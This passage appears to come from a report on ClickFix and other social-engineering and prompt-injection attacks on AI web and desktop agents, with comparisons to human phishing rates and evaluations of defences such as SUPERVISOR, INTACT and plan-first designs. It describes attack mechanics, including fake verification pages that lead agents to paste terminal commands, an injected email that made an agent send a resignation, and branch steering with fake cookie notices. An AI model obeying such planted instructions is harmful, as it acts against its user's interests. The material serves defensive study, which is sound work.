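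Earn-then-Exploit also needs a lot of preparation. The attacker has to know how the company does a particular job, what its agent will search for and which optional feature of its systems would be useful to abuse. ClickFix is profitable for criminals partly because they can show one page to thousands of strangers. Earn-then-Exploit is better suited to a valuable target, or to a common task that many companies' agents do in much the same way.

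### An older model that resisted better

Xu and colleagues also ran their attack on an older model, GLM-5.1, in the same ZCode agent. The attack succeeded in 25.0% of the scenarios, compared with 67.9% on the newer GLM-5.3-Flash. The older model checked more for itself and rejected suspicious actions more often. The newer one worked through the help pages efficiently and went on to the harmful step just as efficiently.

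"Flash" usually means a lighter and faster version of a model, so the difference may reflect size or speed more than age. The comparison also covers only two models. In Trend Micro's test of malicious OpenClaw skills, by contrast, the newer model was the one that resisted.

Newer models have replaced those tested in AgentBait and Earn-then-Exploit, so neither study's success rates should be taken as current. Better training may well have reduced them. But the GLM result is a reason to test each new model rather than assume it will be safer, because an agent that is better at finishing tasks can also be better at carrying out an attacker's instructions.

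## Whether agents are easier to deceive than wary people

In June 2025, weeks after Rehberger published AI ClickFix, Jason Rebholz wrote in *Gullible AI* (2025) that AI is "even more gullible than humans". He argued that an attacker can keep trying different versions of a lure on a model, whereas a person would eventually become suspicious or annoyed and stop listening. Rebholz gives no measurements, and his claim is hard to check because researchers have tested people and agents in different ways and the most striking figure on how people respond to ClickFix comes from 34 page views.

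### A target that attackers can practise on

A scammer has to fool people one at a time, but Guardio points out that a page that fools an AI browser's model can be used on everyone whose browser runs that model. Attackers can get the same browser as their victims and test the page privately until it works. Guardio predicted in its PromptFix report that scammers would automate this testing. It later automated the process itself and took under four minutes to develop a refund scam that fooled Comet.

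Testing lures on people is riskier for attackers than testing them on agents, because people report them. *Phishing Trends Report* (Baker and Cartier, 2026) analyses how four million users of Hoxhunt, a security training company, responded to real and simulated attacks. The fastest 5% of those who report a suspicious email do so within 39 seconds, which can be early enough to protect colleagues who haven't opened it. An agent that recognises a lure may refuse it and continue without reporting it. If the agent keeps no notes between tasks, it won't remember the page when it meets it again the next day.

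An agent's tendency to press on with its task also helps the attacker. In *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026), Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan compare a language model with a worker at a drive-through restaurant. If a customer asks for the contents of the cash drawer, the worker stops and perhaps asks the boss. Schneier and Raghavan call this an "interruption reflex" and think language models lack it, partly because developers train them to please the user and to give an answer instead of admitting ignorance.

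The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* describes an example that OpenAI found in its own browser agent. A user asked the agent to write an out-of-office message. During the task, the agent read an email containing hidden instructions and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive instead. A human assistant would almost certainly have checked with the user before sending a resignation.

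However, OpenAI found this attack itself, by training an AI attacker to write injections, test them in a simulator and improve them using a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions. After a security update, the agent caught the resignation email and asked the user what to do. A fix like this can reach every copy of an agent at once, whereas a company has to train its staff person by person. The similarity between copies therefore helps whoever finds the weakness first, which can be the developer.

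### Twenty visits at 5%

If a lure works on an agent 5% of the time, the agent resists on about 19 visits out of 20 and would look fairly safe in a short test. But the attacker has about a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 visits (1 − 0.95²⁰), and about a 95% chance in 60.

This calculation assumes that the visits are independent, which may not be true when identical copies of an agent visit the same page. Models usually choose their output partly at random, so two copies can act differently. But they have the same training and read the same words, so a page that fools one copy is more likely to fool the others.

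The table compares three situations in which lures succeed on 5% of visits on average. In each, the attacker picks one lure at random and 20 copies of the agent visit it.

| How the lures behave | Chance of at least one success | Chance of five or more |
|---|---|---|
| Every lure works on 5% of visits | 64% | 0.3% |
| One lure in ten works on half of its visits, and the others never work | 10% | 10% |
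| One lure in twenty works every time, and the others never work | 5% | 5% |

The average is one success per 20 visits in all three cases. If the copies tend to fail together, a company that runs 20 of them is more likely to have none deceived, but also far more likely to have several deceived at once.

Real agents seem to fall somewhere between these cases. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes an attack on ChatGPT that worked half the time when tested with the same user request, and Comet bought a watch from Guardio's fake shop in some runs but not in others. Chance clearly plays a part, but a lure can also have a consistent effect. In *Are GUI Agents Focused Enough?* (2026), researchers added misleading icons to the screens of agents that work by clicking. Randomly placed icons sometimes made an agent miss its target but hardly ever attracted the click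 themselves, while icons placed strategically by an attacker consistently drew clicks towards them.

An attacker can also change a page that never works and try again. When Chen and colleagues did this for up to 64 attempts, the success rate rose from 0.49–4% to 31–95%. The simple formula gives nearly the same range, 27–93%, for 64 independent attempts. This match doesn't prove that the attempts were independent. Rewriting the page may have kept later attempts from failing for the same reason as earlier ones.

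A success rate is hard to interpret without the number of attempts. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 4.5, an older model, fell for targeted attacks more than 30% of the time, but doesn't give the number of attempts per attack. If the rate was 30% over ten independent attempts, the rate for a single attempt would be only 3.5%.

### How often people fall for simulated attacks

Many employers send their staff harmless phishing emails and record who falls for them. Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, analysed eight months of these simulations in 2023, covering more than 19,500 employees of UC San Diego Health. An employee failed by clicking the link in the email. The median failure rate was 10% per simulation, but the least effective emails fooled 1% to 2% of recipients and the most effective fooled more than 30%.

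Over the whole study, more than 56% of the employees clicked at least once. Repeated attempts raise the chance of success against people as well as agents. Someone who receives eight emails, with an independent 10% chance of clicking on each, has a 57% chance of clicking at least once. The close match is partly luck, because 10% is a median and the emails varied so much. But Ho and colleagues also found that avoiding one email was a poor predictor of avoiding the next, which is roughly what you would expect if the clicks were independent. Rebholz may be right that a person would tire of repeated attempts from the same stranger, but a scammer can avoid that problem by sending a different story each month.

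Other sources give lower rates for a single attempt:

- According to THE Journal's *Report Emphasizes Importance of Building a Security Culture* (2026), the security company Fortra found that 5.42% of 14 million simulated recipients clicked and 1.99% submitted a password.
- Help Net Security's *Keepnet contributes voice and SMS phishing data to the 2026 Verizon DBIR* quotes median click rates of 1.4% for email simulations and 2% for those that used phones.
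- Pistachio's *A Year of Phishing Behaviour in SMB and Mid-Market Organisations* covers 123,692 people, of whom 1.57% gave away their login details in their very first simulation.

These figures describe ordinary employees, and a wary person should do better. How much better depends on whether caution can be taught, and the evidence on that conflicts. In the San Diego study, employees who were trained after failing a simulation had an average failure rate only 2% lower than those who received no training. How recently someone had completed the annual security course made no significant difference. More than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds, which is hardly enough time to read the material. Baker and Cartier report much better results from Hoxhunt's own programme, where failures on emails with malicious attachments fell from 11% to under 2% in a year.

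The San Diego study is better evidence of whether training causes an improvement, because the hospital assigned employees to the training groups at random and kept an untrained group for comparison. Hoxhunt's figures track its customers' staff over time, and the company sells the training. Frequent practice may still work better than a page people close after ten seconds. In the San Diego study, people who completed interactive training were 19% less likely to click on a later email, though they may have been more careful to begin with.

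Even trained people struggle with attacks in an unfamiliar format. When Hoxhunt began simulating attacks through calendar invitations, the failure rate reached 24%, at least four times its usual rate. ClickFix is also unfamiliar to many employees, because their training has mostly taught them to distrust links and attachments.

### The 60% figure for ClickFix

None of these simulations measured ClickFix, which requires several steps after the first click, and some people will stop along the way.

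In *The Industrialization of “ClickFix”* (2025), the security company Hudson Rock reports that some campaigns infected nearly 60% of the visitors who interacted with the lure. The figure comes from the control panel of ErrTraffic, a kit that criminals can buy for $800. ErrTraffic garbles the text on a hijacked website and shows the visitor a button that supposedly repairs it. The panel had recorded 34 views and 20 clicks on the button, and Hudson Rock thinks this was probably a test campaign. The panel's other numbers also look odd, since its shares for Windows and Android add up to 105%.

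The 20 visitors may not have seen a command at all, because the panel belonged to version 2 of the kit. Censys' researchers obtained the kit's source code from a badly configured server, and the company's *ErrTraffic* reports that only version 3 has a mode in which visitors paste a command. The other modes offer a download presented as a browser update or a missing font. The 60% therefore comes from counting button presses, probably by very few people, and can't serve as a rate for ClickFix.

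Better figures may come from employers. Beauceron Security's *Beauceron Launches Industry-First ClickFix Phishing Simulations* describes a product that tracks which employees follow a link to a fake verification page and which of them press the copy button. No one appears to have published the share of employees who then run the copied command in such a simulation. ClickFix's popularity with criminals shows that it works on enough people to be profitable, but a very low success rate can be enough if thousands of people see the page.

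### Comparing people and agents fairly

AgentBait's average success rate of 67.5% against agents is not directly comparable with a 5% click rate in a workplace simulation. Most people in a simulation never reach the fake page, because they ignore the email or don't notice it. AgentBait's agents started on the page and had a task to finish there.

Counting only the people who clicked would be fairer. In Fortra's figures, 5.42% of recipients clicked and 1.99% submitted a password, so about 37% of those who clicked submitted one. The true share may be higher, since some of the simulations may not have asked for a password. The agents in AgentBait gave away sensitive details, such as card numbers, in 56.4% of the tasks that called for it. The agents still did worse than the people, but the gap is far smaller than in the headline figures.

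This is a rough comparison. People who click are probably less careful than people who don't, so the human figure makes people seem easier to deceive than they are. AgentBait used GPT-4o, so its figure makes agents seem easier to deceive than current ones are. An agent on a malicious page may be best compared with an employee who has already clicked the link. Wary people get much of their protection from not clicking, and an agent that opens whatever its search returns lacks that protection.

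Wu and colleagues tested only agents in AgentBait, so their results don't show how people would have fared on the same pages. A direct test would give people and agents the same task, interrupt both with the same harmless fake check, and record who copied the command, who opened a terminal and who pressed Enter. Each step matters because people and agents may give up at different points. Many people have never opened a terminal and might stop at that step, while Claude found the terminal from a picture.

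The result could also depend on which page is tested. ErrTraffic's script shuts down when it detects automation software such as Playwright, which controlled the browsers in AgentBait. On that kit's pages, AgentBait's agents would probably have been safer than any person because they would never have seen the lure.

### Knowing what a command does

Agents can understand the command, which gives them a clear advantage over most people. A leading model can usually explain what a command downloads and where from, and can often decode it if it is obfuscated, even when the text would mean nothing to an office worker. But this ability only helps if something prompts the agent to use it before running the command. In one version of Rehberger's test, Claude typed out a visible command and ran it.

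People have a similar problem. In Pistachio's data, 28.53% of IT staff and 30.27% of software developers clicked on at least one simulated phishing email in a year. Rates across all departments ranged from 26.35% to 41.31%, so technical staff did better than many of their colleagues but were far from immune. Pistachio's explanation is that people who know what to look for don't always act on it when a convincing email arrives in the middle of a task. The same may apply to agents, which are always in the middle of a task.

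Newer models seem to use their knowledge more often. Claude Opus 4.5 recognised the trick in the malicious OpenClaw skills, while the older GPT-4o went along with it. According to OpenAI, early models often obeyed a plain instruction inserted in a Wikipedia article, and smarter models are less vulnerable to this. OpenAI also says that most of the attacks it knows of against ChatGPT fail because the model refuses, though it gives no rate.

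Attackers have adapted, so repeating old tests overstates the improvement. The attacks in *Multimodal-SEA* still deceived newer models, and they deceived GLM 5.3 Flash about three times as often as Claude Opus 5. That gap is wider than the one between the best and worst departments in Pistachio's data. For someone choosing an agent, which model it uses may matter more than whether agents in general are easier to deceive than people.

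OpenAI expects a "maximally intelligent" model to eventually resist social engineering better than a human would, but says that using one won't always be feasible or worth the cost. Someone who runs a cheap model to sort email may therefore have an assistant that is easier to deceive than the best test results suggest.

### Whether to call it social engineering

Social engineering normally means manipulating people into giving up information or access. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* calls prompt injection a type of social engineering attack specific to conversational AI. The company's March 2026 article bases an argument about defence on this idea.

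The attack that worked in half of the tests was an email that looked like a friendly follow-up from a colleague about a company restructuring. It listed a few ordinary chores, such as finalising job descriptions, and stated that the recipient's AI assistant was fully authorised to retrieve an employee's details and submit them to a compliance system, which in fact belonged to the attacker. A filter that looks for suspicious commands would find little in this email. To catch such emails, it would have to recognise lies, often without the context needed to do so.

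OpenAI therefore compares an agent to a customer-service worker who can issue refunds. Customers will sometimes lie to or threaten the worker, and the employer expects some of them to succeed. It therefore caps the refunds and has other systems flag suspicious messages, rather than relying on the worker's judgement alone. OpenAI argues that developers should limit an agent's powers in the same way, so that a successful deception does limited damage.

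The Decoder had objected to the comparison when OpenAI made it in connection with the update that stopped the resignation email. It argues that scams exploit human weaknesses such as inattention and trust, whereas prompt injection exploits a technical flaw in language models, which can't reliably distinguish their user's instructions from an attacker's. People can learn to spot scams, but only the developer can fix the model. In The Decoder's view, the comparison shifts responsibility onto users, or at least suggests that it's acceptable for agents to fall for scams because people do.

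The Decoder is right about the flaw, but its contrast between agents and people assumes that people are easy to train, which the San Diego study gives reason to doubt. OpenAI's argument from March 2026 also does not blame users. An employer that caps refunds has accepted responsibility for the worker's mistakes, and setting similar limits on an agent is mostly the developer's job. The objection applies better to OpenAI's advice that users give agents narrow instructions, stay logged out where possible and check each confirmation request carefully. People use agents to avoid this sort of attention, and employees who close a training page within ten seconds may not read confirmation requests closely either.

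Wu and colleagues count AgentBait as social engineering and say it involves no prompt injection, whereas OpenAI treats prompt injection as a kind of social engineering. Rehberger's page could be classed as either, since it persuaded Claude with a fake verification check but also counts as indirect prompt injection.

Wu and colleagues also write that agents inherit the "cognitive blind spots" that scammers exploit in people, but they suggest technical causes. They attribute agents' trust in official-sounding words to training text dominated by sources such as Wikipedia and official documents, and their acceptance of extra steps to a tendency to keep the text coherent. Their experiments show that both kinds of wording can deceive agents but don't test these explanations. A model trained on human writing could have learned to defer to authority from the people who wrote it, in which case the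 human and technical explanations would overlap.

Schneier and Raghavan think the difference between language models and people is more fundamental. People judge a request by weighing what they see and hear, who is asking and what is appropriate in the situation. Schneier and Raghavan think a language model reduces all three to similarities between pieces of text. They also think it falls for flattery, appeals to what everyone else is doing and false urgency that "wouldn't fool a third-grader".

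Schneier and Raghavan also acknowledge that people fail, especially when a scammer has time to change how the victim sees the situation. One caller posing as a police officer got fast-food managers to strip-search their employees. They argue from examples like this and give no failure rates for people or models. Earn-then-Exploit also builds up to its harmful request gradually.

These views lead to different predictions. If OpenAI's comparison is right, a more persuasive story should work better, even when the harmful action stays the same. AgentBait and Earn-then-Exploit both support this, since official-sounding language and references to policies made their attacks more effective.

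If the flaw is mainly technical, attacks should also work without any story that could persuade a person, and they do. *AgentHijack* steered an agent with a computed pattern in an image, and Choi and colleagues falsified the labels on the data an agent reads. Calling these attacks social engineering would stretch the term, and teaching an agent to recognise scams would do little to stop them.

If Schneier and Raghavan are right, agents will fall for tricks that would fool almost no person. The resignation email and the BioShocking puzzle, which accepted five as the sum of two and two, both fit this prediction. AgentBait's results support it less clearly. Urgency and appeals to what others had done were the least effective kinds of persuasion in AgentBait, and most of the failed attacks ended in a refusal. The agents seem to have a kind of interruption reflex, but a request for a card number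 triggers it far more reliably than a download does.

The comparison with people shows the limits of one technical defense against ClickFix. A model that could always tell its user's instructions from text on a web page would ignore a page's order to email someone the user's files. But it would still have to use what it reads to work out how to finish a task, and a fake check gives false information about what the task requires. People can already tell their employer's instructions from a stranger's, and some still paste the command because they believe the website needs it. An agent would also have to question the page's explanation, or be unable to run the command if it accepts it.

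## Defences at each stage of the attack

Suppose a user asks a desktop agent to summarise an article on a small company's website. Attackers have hijacked the site, so the agent sees a fake Cloudflare check. Clicking its button copies a command to the clipboard, and the instructions tell the visitor to open a terminal, paste the command and press Enter. The attack succeeds only if the agent loads the page, reads it, decides to comply and carries out the steps, and the command then does what the attackers intended. Defences at the early stages mostly depend on recognising the page as malicious, while some later ones work even if the agent is fooled.

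### Loading the page

Browsers can check an address against a list of known malicious sites. Microsoft's SmartScreen, for example, warns Edge users when they open a ClickFix page it recognises. But new pages take time to reach such lists, as Guardio found with its fake shop, and a hijacked site may have had a good reputation for years.

A developer could instead let the agent open only well-known sites. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) gives two reasons why this isn't enough. Many trusted sites redirect visitors to other addresses, so an attacker can use a link to a trusted site to send the agent to a site the attacker controls. Strict lists also cause frequent false alarms, so people get used to clicking through warnings without thinking.

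Before ChatGPT loads a page automatically, OpenAI checks whether the exact address appears in an index of public pages, built by a crawler with no access to users' conversations. If it doesn't, ChatGPT tries another site or warns the user. The check is meant to stop an agent from leaking a secret by requesting an address that contains it, since such an address is unlikely to be in the index. It would do little against the fake verification page, because the hijacked company's address is probably in the index. OpenAI says the check doesn't guarantee that a page's content is trustworthy.

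### Reading the page

An input filter examines content before it reaches the agent and tries to separate malicious instructions from ordinary text. OpenAI says such filters usually miss fully developed attacks, which work like lies. The fake verification page, for example, falsely claims that the check requires running a command. A filter could flag pages that both write to the clipboard and mention a terminal. This would probably catch crude copies of the scam, but it would also flag many genuine installation guides.

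Other defences hide untrusted parts of a page from the agent. According to Iqbal, Chrome's agent leaves out frames (pages embedded in other pages) from sites unrelated to the task. In another system, the site's owner or a language model labels the areas that contain outsiders' content. A single mislabelled element raised the attack success rate against that system from 0% to 6%. Hiding outsiders' content doesn't help when the attacker controls the whole page.

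### Training the agent to refuse

In adversarial training, developers attack their own agent and train it to resist the attacks that succeed. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how the automated attacker behind the resignation email searches for injections that work. OpenAI trains the agent to resist them, then repeats the search on the new version. It also uses the attacks to improve monitoring and other safeguards around the model, but still considers prompt injection "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

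Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5's largest gains in agent safety over Opus 4.8 were in resistance to prompt injection. According to The Decoder, no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios with Anthropic's own software. In a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, the attacks' success rate after 15 attempts fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5.

If the 129 scenarios were independent, zero successful attacks would still be consistent with a true success rate of up to about 2.3%. The kind of attack matters more than this uncertainty, because the conversational scams in *Multimodal-SEA* sometimes deceived the same model. An agent that rejects nearly all injected instructions may therefore still believe a false story.

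An agent's resistance to attack can also depend on the environment it works in. VentureBeat reports that all 200 attacks on the older Opus 4.6 failed in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface, which is where ClickFix takes place, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without extra safeguards. After 200 attempts, the success rate was 78.6% without the safeguards and 57.1% with them.

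If the attempts had been independent, each with a 17.8% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would have reached 98% after 20 attempts. The lower figure after 200 suggests that the model resisted some attacks almost every time but was much more vulnerable to others.

### Written rules and the handoff

Developers can also write cautions into an agent's standing instructions. Three of the five frameworks that Wu and colleagues tested had them. Agent-E's was about login and CAPTCHA requests, LiteWebAgent's was to stay within the current task, and SeeAct's was to stop if an action was harmful. As a group, these three resisted AgentBait's lures no better than the other two, probably because the model still had to recognise that a particular request was harmful or outside the task.

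The handoff has the same weakness, since the reworded dialog in Embrace the Red apparently no longer counted as a CAPTCHA. A better rule would depend on the requested action instead of the page's appearance. For example, an agent could stop whenever a website tells it to open a terminal, whether the page calls this a CAPTCHA, a repair or an update. It would also need to tell the user what the page had asked for, so that the user doesn't finish the attack.

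### Checking the action against the task

Wu and colleagues built SUPERVISOR, a defence that checks an agent's actions before the browser carries them out. It uses the same two tests they use to classify AgentBait's lures: whether the page contradicts information the agent already has, and whether the action fits the user's goal.

To check the page, SUPERVISOR extracts facts from the task's background information. A language model compares these facts with the button or form the agent wants to use and the surrounding text. For example, if the facts include the address of a company's personnel department, SUPERVISOR can detect when a form would send a reply to an address that differs by one letter.

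For the action, SUPERVISOR works out from the user's request what the task should allow. It sorts actions into three levels:

- browsing
- risky clicks, such as downloads and granting permissions
- changing or submitting content

SUPERVISOR classifies what the agent types as ordinary text, personal information or sensitive details such as card numbers. Many agents record every action on a button as a "click", so a language model has to infer whether a click would start a download. SUPERVISOR blocks any action that exceeds the task's limits and records the reason.

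SUPERVISOR cut AgentBait's success rate by an average of 78.1% in relative terms, which would leave roughly 15% of attacks succeeding. In a separate sample of 100 tasks, 17.3% of attacks succeeded, ranging from 9.3% on SeeAct to 26.0% on Browser Use. SUPERVISOR worked about equally well with seven models doing the checking, including the small Qwen3-8B, so a developer may not need an expensive one.

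The defence reduced performance modestly. Tasks took 7.7% longer, and the share of 500 ordinary web tasks that agents completed fell from 81.7% to 79.0%. AGrail, a rival system, reduced attacks by 63.9% but lowered completion to 72.4%. General safety advice in the agent's instructions barely affected performance but gave the weakest protection.

Wu and colleagues examined 50 attacks that got past SUPERVISOR. On text-heavy pages, it sometimes missed contradictions, such as a discount on Apple products when, according to the background, authorised sellers never discount them. It also allowed too much when the request was vague, such as "complete the form". In one case, it treated an office address as ordinary text instead of personal information.

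On the fake verification page, SUPERVISOR would probably stop an agent from downloading a program if the user had only asked it to read an article. If the user had asked the agent to install a video player, SUPERVISOR would have to allow downloads, and on an unfamiliar site it might have no information showing that the page was fake. SUPERVISOR covers only browser actions, so a desktop version would need a rule for opening a terminal.

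The evaluation favoured SUPERVISOR because the researchers designed the attacks around the same two tests that it applies. They leave open how it would perform against attackers who adapt to it. The checking model would be an obvious target for such attackers because it also reads text from the malicious page.

### Asking who authorised the action

Xu and colleagues propose a stricter principle, called action-authorization separation. A web page may give an agent information, but it can't authorise the agent to do anything sensitive. Before the agent performs an action on a list of sensitive operations, it checks three things:

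1. **Source:** the action must come from the user or a system rule, unless the user has explicitly endorsed it in the current conversation.
2. **Necessity:** there must be no safe way to reach the user's goal without the action.
3. **Authorization:** the company's permission table must allow whoever requested the action to perform that kind of operation. The table refuses anything it doesn't explicitly list.

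The agent may continue only if all three checks pass. Otherwise it takes a safe route to the goal or reports that it is stuck.

In Xu and colleagues' connector scenario, a website helped an agent connect two business systems, then instructed it to load a set of rules. The request failed every check because it came from an outside website, the systems were already working, and the permission table didn't allow that website to load rules. None of these checks required the agent to decide whether the website was trustworthy.

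The researchers repeated the same 56 scenarios on Codex and ZCode, where the attack had succeeded in most. With the three checks, the attack never succeeded, and both agents completed every task, up from 94.6% for Codex and 92.9% for ZCode without a defence. The checks therefore seem to have helped the agents stay on task.

These results are surprisingly good for a defence that is only a system prompt. No separate program enforces the checks, so the model reading the attacker's page also has to decide where a request came from and whether it is necessary. Wu and colleagues found that prompts with broad safety advice did little, but they tested an older model. Xu and colleagues gave newer models a list of operations and a table of permissions. The experiments don't show which of these differences mattered.

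The scenarios also suited the necessity check because every task had a safe solution that avoided the harmful action, so the attacker's claim of necessity was always false. Xu and colleagues didn't rewrite the attack to target the checks. An attacker who knew about them could try to convince the agent that the user had already endorsed the action, or that the safe route had stopped working.

A company can write a permission table for its reimbursement system, but a person using an AI browser at home is unlikely to have one. The source check would still help that person by rejecting the fake verification page's command. But it would also reject a genuine installation command from a software maker's website until the user endorsed it, so the user would have to tell the two apart.

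Xu and colleagues compared their defence with others by turning each rival into a prompt. One of these was CaMeL, which normally relies on a program outside the model to enforce its rules. The success rates of 14.3% and 0% they report against this version of CaMeL are therefore weak evidence of how well the original design works.

### Judging elements by what they are

In an ordinary browser, a paragraph of text can't send an email, whatever the paragraph says. But an agent might read the paragraph, believe it and send the email with the user's account. INTACT, which Iqbal presented in October 2026, tries to restore the browser's limits for agents. It works in four steps:

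1. As the page loads, INTACT records which party's script created or changed each element, such as a button, link or piece of text.
2. It labels each element with the things it can do. A link can open another page, for example, but a heading outside a link can't.
3. It shows the language model one element at a time, together with the user's request and a record of the steps chosen so far. The model decides whether the task needs that element.
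4. The harness carries out only actions that the element supports, and asks the user before acting on anything from a third party.

The record of who made each element matters because browsers treat anything a third party's script adds to a page as the site's own. On 1,270 real pages, the standard method of identifying third-party elements missed 58.7% of them.

To test INTACT, Iqbal inserted one attack into each of 1,091 pages and instructed the model to obey injected instructions, as if the attacker had already persuaded it. A conventional agent, which reads the whole page at once, included the attacker's action in its plan on 73.1% of the pages. With INTACT, the action entered the plan on 12.8% of the pages, and each of those attacks could at most produce a request for the user's consent.

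INTACT worked much better against some attacks than others. When the attacker used a piece of text to direct the agent to a different element, only 8 of 545 attacks got through, because the model never saw both elements together. When the attacker supplied the element to use, 132 of 546 got through. In 101 of these cases, the model clicked the attacker's "Continue" button, which looked like an ordinary next step and is the kind of button a fake verification check relies on.

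The user would then have to refuse the request. On clean pages, 979 of the 1,091 tasks would have needed no consent request, so people might pay attention when INTACT does make one. However, in 58 of the other 112 tasks, the request concerned a real cookie or privacy dialog. Users may get used to approving small dialogs that block a page, and could mistake a fake check for one.

INTACT spends a median of 83 seconds planning per page, compared with 2.5 seconds for the conventional agent. Iqbal estimates that running more of the model's decisions in parallel could reduce this to 12.5 seconds, but hasn't built that version. The planning cost roughly doubled but stayed below half a cent for a typical task.

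Iqbal also reports that isolation reduced functionality on 3.7% of tasks. A language model assessed this from the plans, which nobody carried out, and its results were inconclusive for about a third of them. It rated 10% of INTACT's plans inappropriate, compared with 4.9% of the conventional agent's, so the loss in practice could be larger.

INTACT's main limitation against ClickFix is that it assumes the website is honest. On an attacker's own site, the malicious button belongs to the site and really can be clicked, so it wouldn't trigger INTACT's consent request. INTACT might do better on hijacked sites, because Embrace the Red notes that criminals often insert the lure as a frame, and INTACT would treat a frame from another domain as third-party content. That protection would disappear if the criminals changed the site's own files. INTACT also covers only web pages, so it doesn't control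 what an agent does in a terminal.

### Fixing the plan before the agent looks

An agent can't add a malicious step to its plan if the plan is complete before the agent sees the page. CaMeL, a 2025 design for agents that work with text, uses this idea. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) adapted it to agents that operate a computer.

One system uses two models. The planner sees the user's request but never the screen, and it writes the whole plan as a short program before anything starts. A second model looks at the screen and returns the information the plan needs, such as where the search box is or whether a page has loaded. Separate software runs the plan and uses this information to choose among branches the planner has already written.

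If the user asks for a summary of an article, the plan will contain steps for opening a browser and reading a page. It doesn't need a step for pasting a command into a terminal. The fake verification page can include instructions to paste one, but the second model can't add that step to the plan. This protection doesn't depend on either model recognising the scam.

Planning is difficult because the plan has to cover everything the screen might show, such as a browser that is already open or a click that fails. The plans therefore averaged 213 lines of code and about 40 branches, and roughly half of each plan never ran.

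Foerster and colleagues say their design keeps up to 57% of the performance of frontier models on OSWorld, a set of computer tasks. The figure comes from 109 tasks, apparently those that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved without the defence. The protected agent solved 62 of them (57%) in at least one of five attempts, but only 31 (28%) in a single attempt. A user who can't tell which of five attempts succeeded would get a success rate closer to 28%. Planner quality affected performance most, so newer models may narrow the gap.

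An attacker can still influence which branch the program takes, a technique Foerster and colleagues call branch steering. Cookie notices are an easy target because they appear on so many websites that a useful plan must include a step such as "if there is a cookie notice, find its button and click it". The researchers disguised an advertisement as a cookie notice. When the program requested the notice's position, the second model returned the advertisement's position instead. The agent followed its plan correctly, but because this information was false, its click opened a website of the attacker's choice.

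Foerster and colleagues tried two ways to detect fake notices. Comparing the screenshot with the page's underlying code exposed simple advertisements that the code labelled as advertisements, but failed on a type that let the attacker write a cookie label into the code instead. They also asked an independent model for a second opinion, but it couldn't reliably tell fake notices from real ones without raising false alarms on legitimate pages. When the researchers altered the pixels of an advertisement so that the second model returned false positions, this got past the independent model as well.

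A fake CAPTCHA could steer an agent in the same way, because a plan for browsing the web also has to allow for verification checks. If the plan is to hand these checks to the user, the user will get the fake one too. If the plan is to tick the box, the agent may tick it and let the page write to the clipboard, but the attack should stop there because the plan has no step for pasting.

Installing software is again the dangerous case, because a plan could reasonably include finding the installation command on a website and running it in a terminal. An attacker who controls the page can then supply the command without adding a step to the plan. The original CaMeL also has rules about which data an action may use, and these might help. Foerster and colleagues left them out because a click has no fixed meaning that a rule could refer to. Rules are easier to write for terminal commands, so a future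 version might add some for those.

### Sources, sinks and confirmation

OpenAI uses source-and-sink analysis, an established method in software security, to decide which of an agent's powers to limit. A source is a way for an attacker to influence the system, such as a web page. A sink is an ability that becomes dangerous in the wrong circumstances, such as sending information to someone else. An attack needs both, so a developer who can't make the source safe can control the sink.

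OpenAI's main example is Safe Url, which detects when an agent is about to send a third party information from the conversation. ChatGPT then either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the transfer and tells the agent to find another way. Safe Url also covers page visits and bookmarks in Atlas. Small applications that ChatGPT creates run in a sandbox, a closed environment that can detect unexpected communication and ask for the user's consent.

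Safe Url checks for information being sent out, so it might catch a page that tricks an agent into sending the user's email address. A ClickFix page instead gives the agent a harmful command to run. The sink is the agent's ability to run that command, so a developer would need to put a control there. This could be as simple as requiring approval for any command that downloads and runs a program.

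The user then decides whether to approve the action, and a vague question gives them little help. If the agent reports that a website requires verification and asks whether to continue, most people will say yes. A request to run a program from an unknown server gives them a better chance of spotting the attack. The harness should therefore describe the action instead of letting the model repeat the page's explanation. OpenAI's point about warnings also applies, since people who have to approve every harmless command will soon stop reading the requests.

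### When the command runs

If the other defences fail, the damage depends on what the command can reach. Embrace the Red recommends isolating the agent's computer, limiting its network access and monitoring what it does. A developer can give the agent a virtual machine, a simulated computer separate from the user's own and easy to erase after each task. Malware running there can't directly read the files on the user's laptop.

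Malicious code running in a virtual machine can still read whatever is on that machine. Rehberger points out that isolated machines often hold passwords, access keys or source code. An agent that reads public web pages needs none of these, but one that manages someone's email needs access to the account, and isolation won't stop an attacker from using that access. Keeping secrets off the machine therefore works best when each agent has a narrow job.

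Network limits can stop the command from fetching its payload or sending out stolen data. Xu and colleagues recommend that companies let agents send data only to approved destinations and require a second confirmation for sensitive transfers. Blocking only known malicious domains is less strict but interferes less with normal work. Microsoft expanded this blocking after finding that people ran ClickFix commands on thousands of devices each month in early 2025, even on machines monitored by security software. Its researchers extracted new malicious domains from the commands and blocked them, so later victims' computers couldn't download the payload.

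Mascellino (2026), in *ClickFix Attack Hides VBScript Payload in Browser Cache*, describes pages that store a malicious script in the browser's cache, where browsers keep copies of website files, before the command runs. The attackers did this to get around the Run dialog's length limit. The command may then not need to download anything, so a block on later downloads could come too late. Limits on outgoing data would still make it harder to send anything stolen to the attackers.

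Developers can also remove the agent's access to a terminal. This would have stopped Rehberger's demonstration, and an agent that only books travel or reads articles doesn't need one. A programming agent can't work without running commands, so its developer has to rely on isolation and approval instead.

Removing the terminal doesn't stop every kind of ClickFix either. *ClickFix Moves into the Browser to Steal Cryptocurrency* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a campaign that runs its malicious code inside the browser. An AI browser with no terminal could be exposed to a similar attack if it can run code on web pages, particularly when the user is logged in to a financial account.

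### Defences designed for people

Companies already have defences against ClickFix on their employees' computers, and Microsoft recommends using several of them together. Whether they also work for agents depends on how each one stops the attack.

| Defence against human ClickFix | What stops the attack | Does it work for agents? |
|---|---|---|
| Teaching people to recognise lures | The person's suspicion | No, though adversarial training has a similar aim |
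| A browser warning about a malicious page | The person's decision to turn back | Only if the browser blocks the page or the agent obeys the warning |
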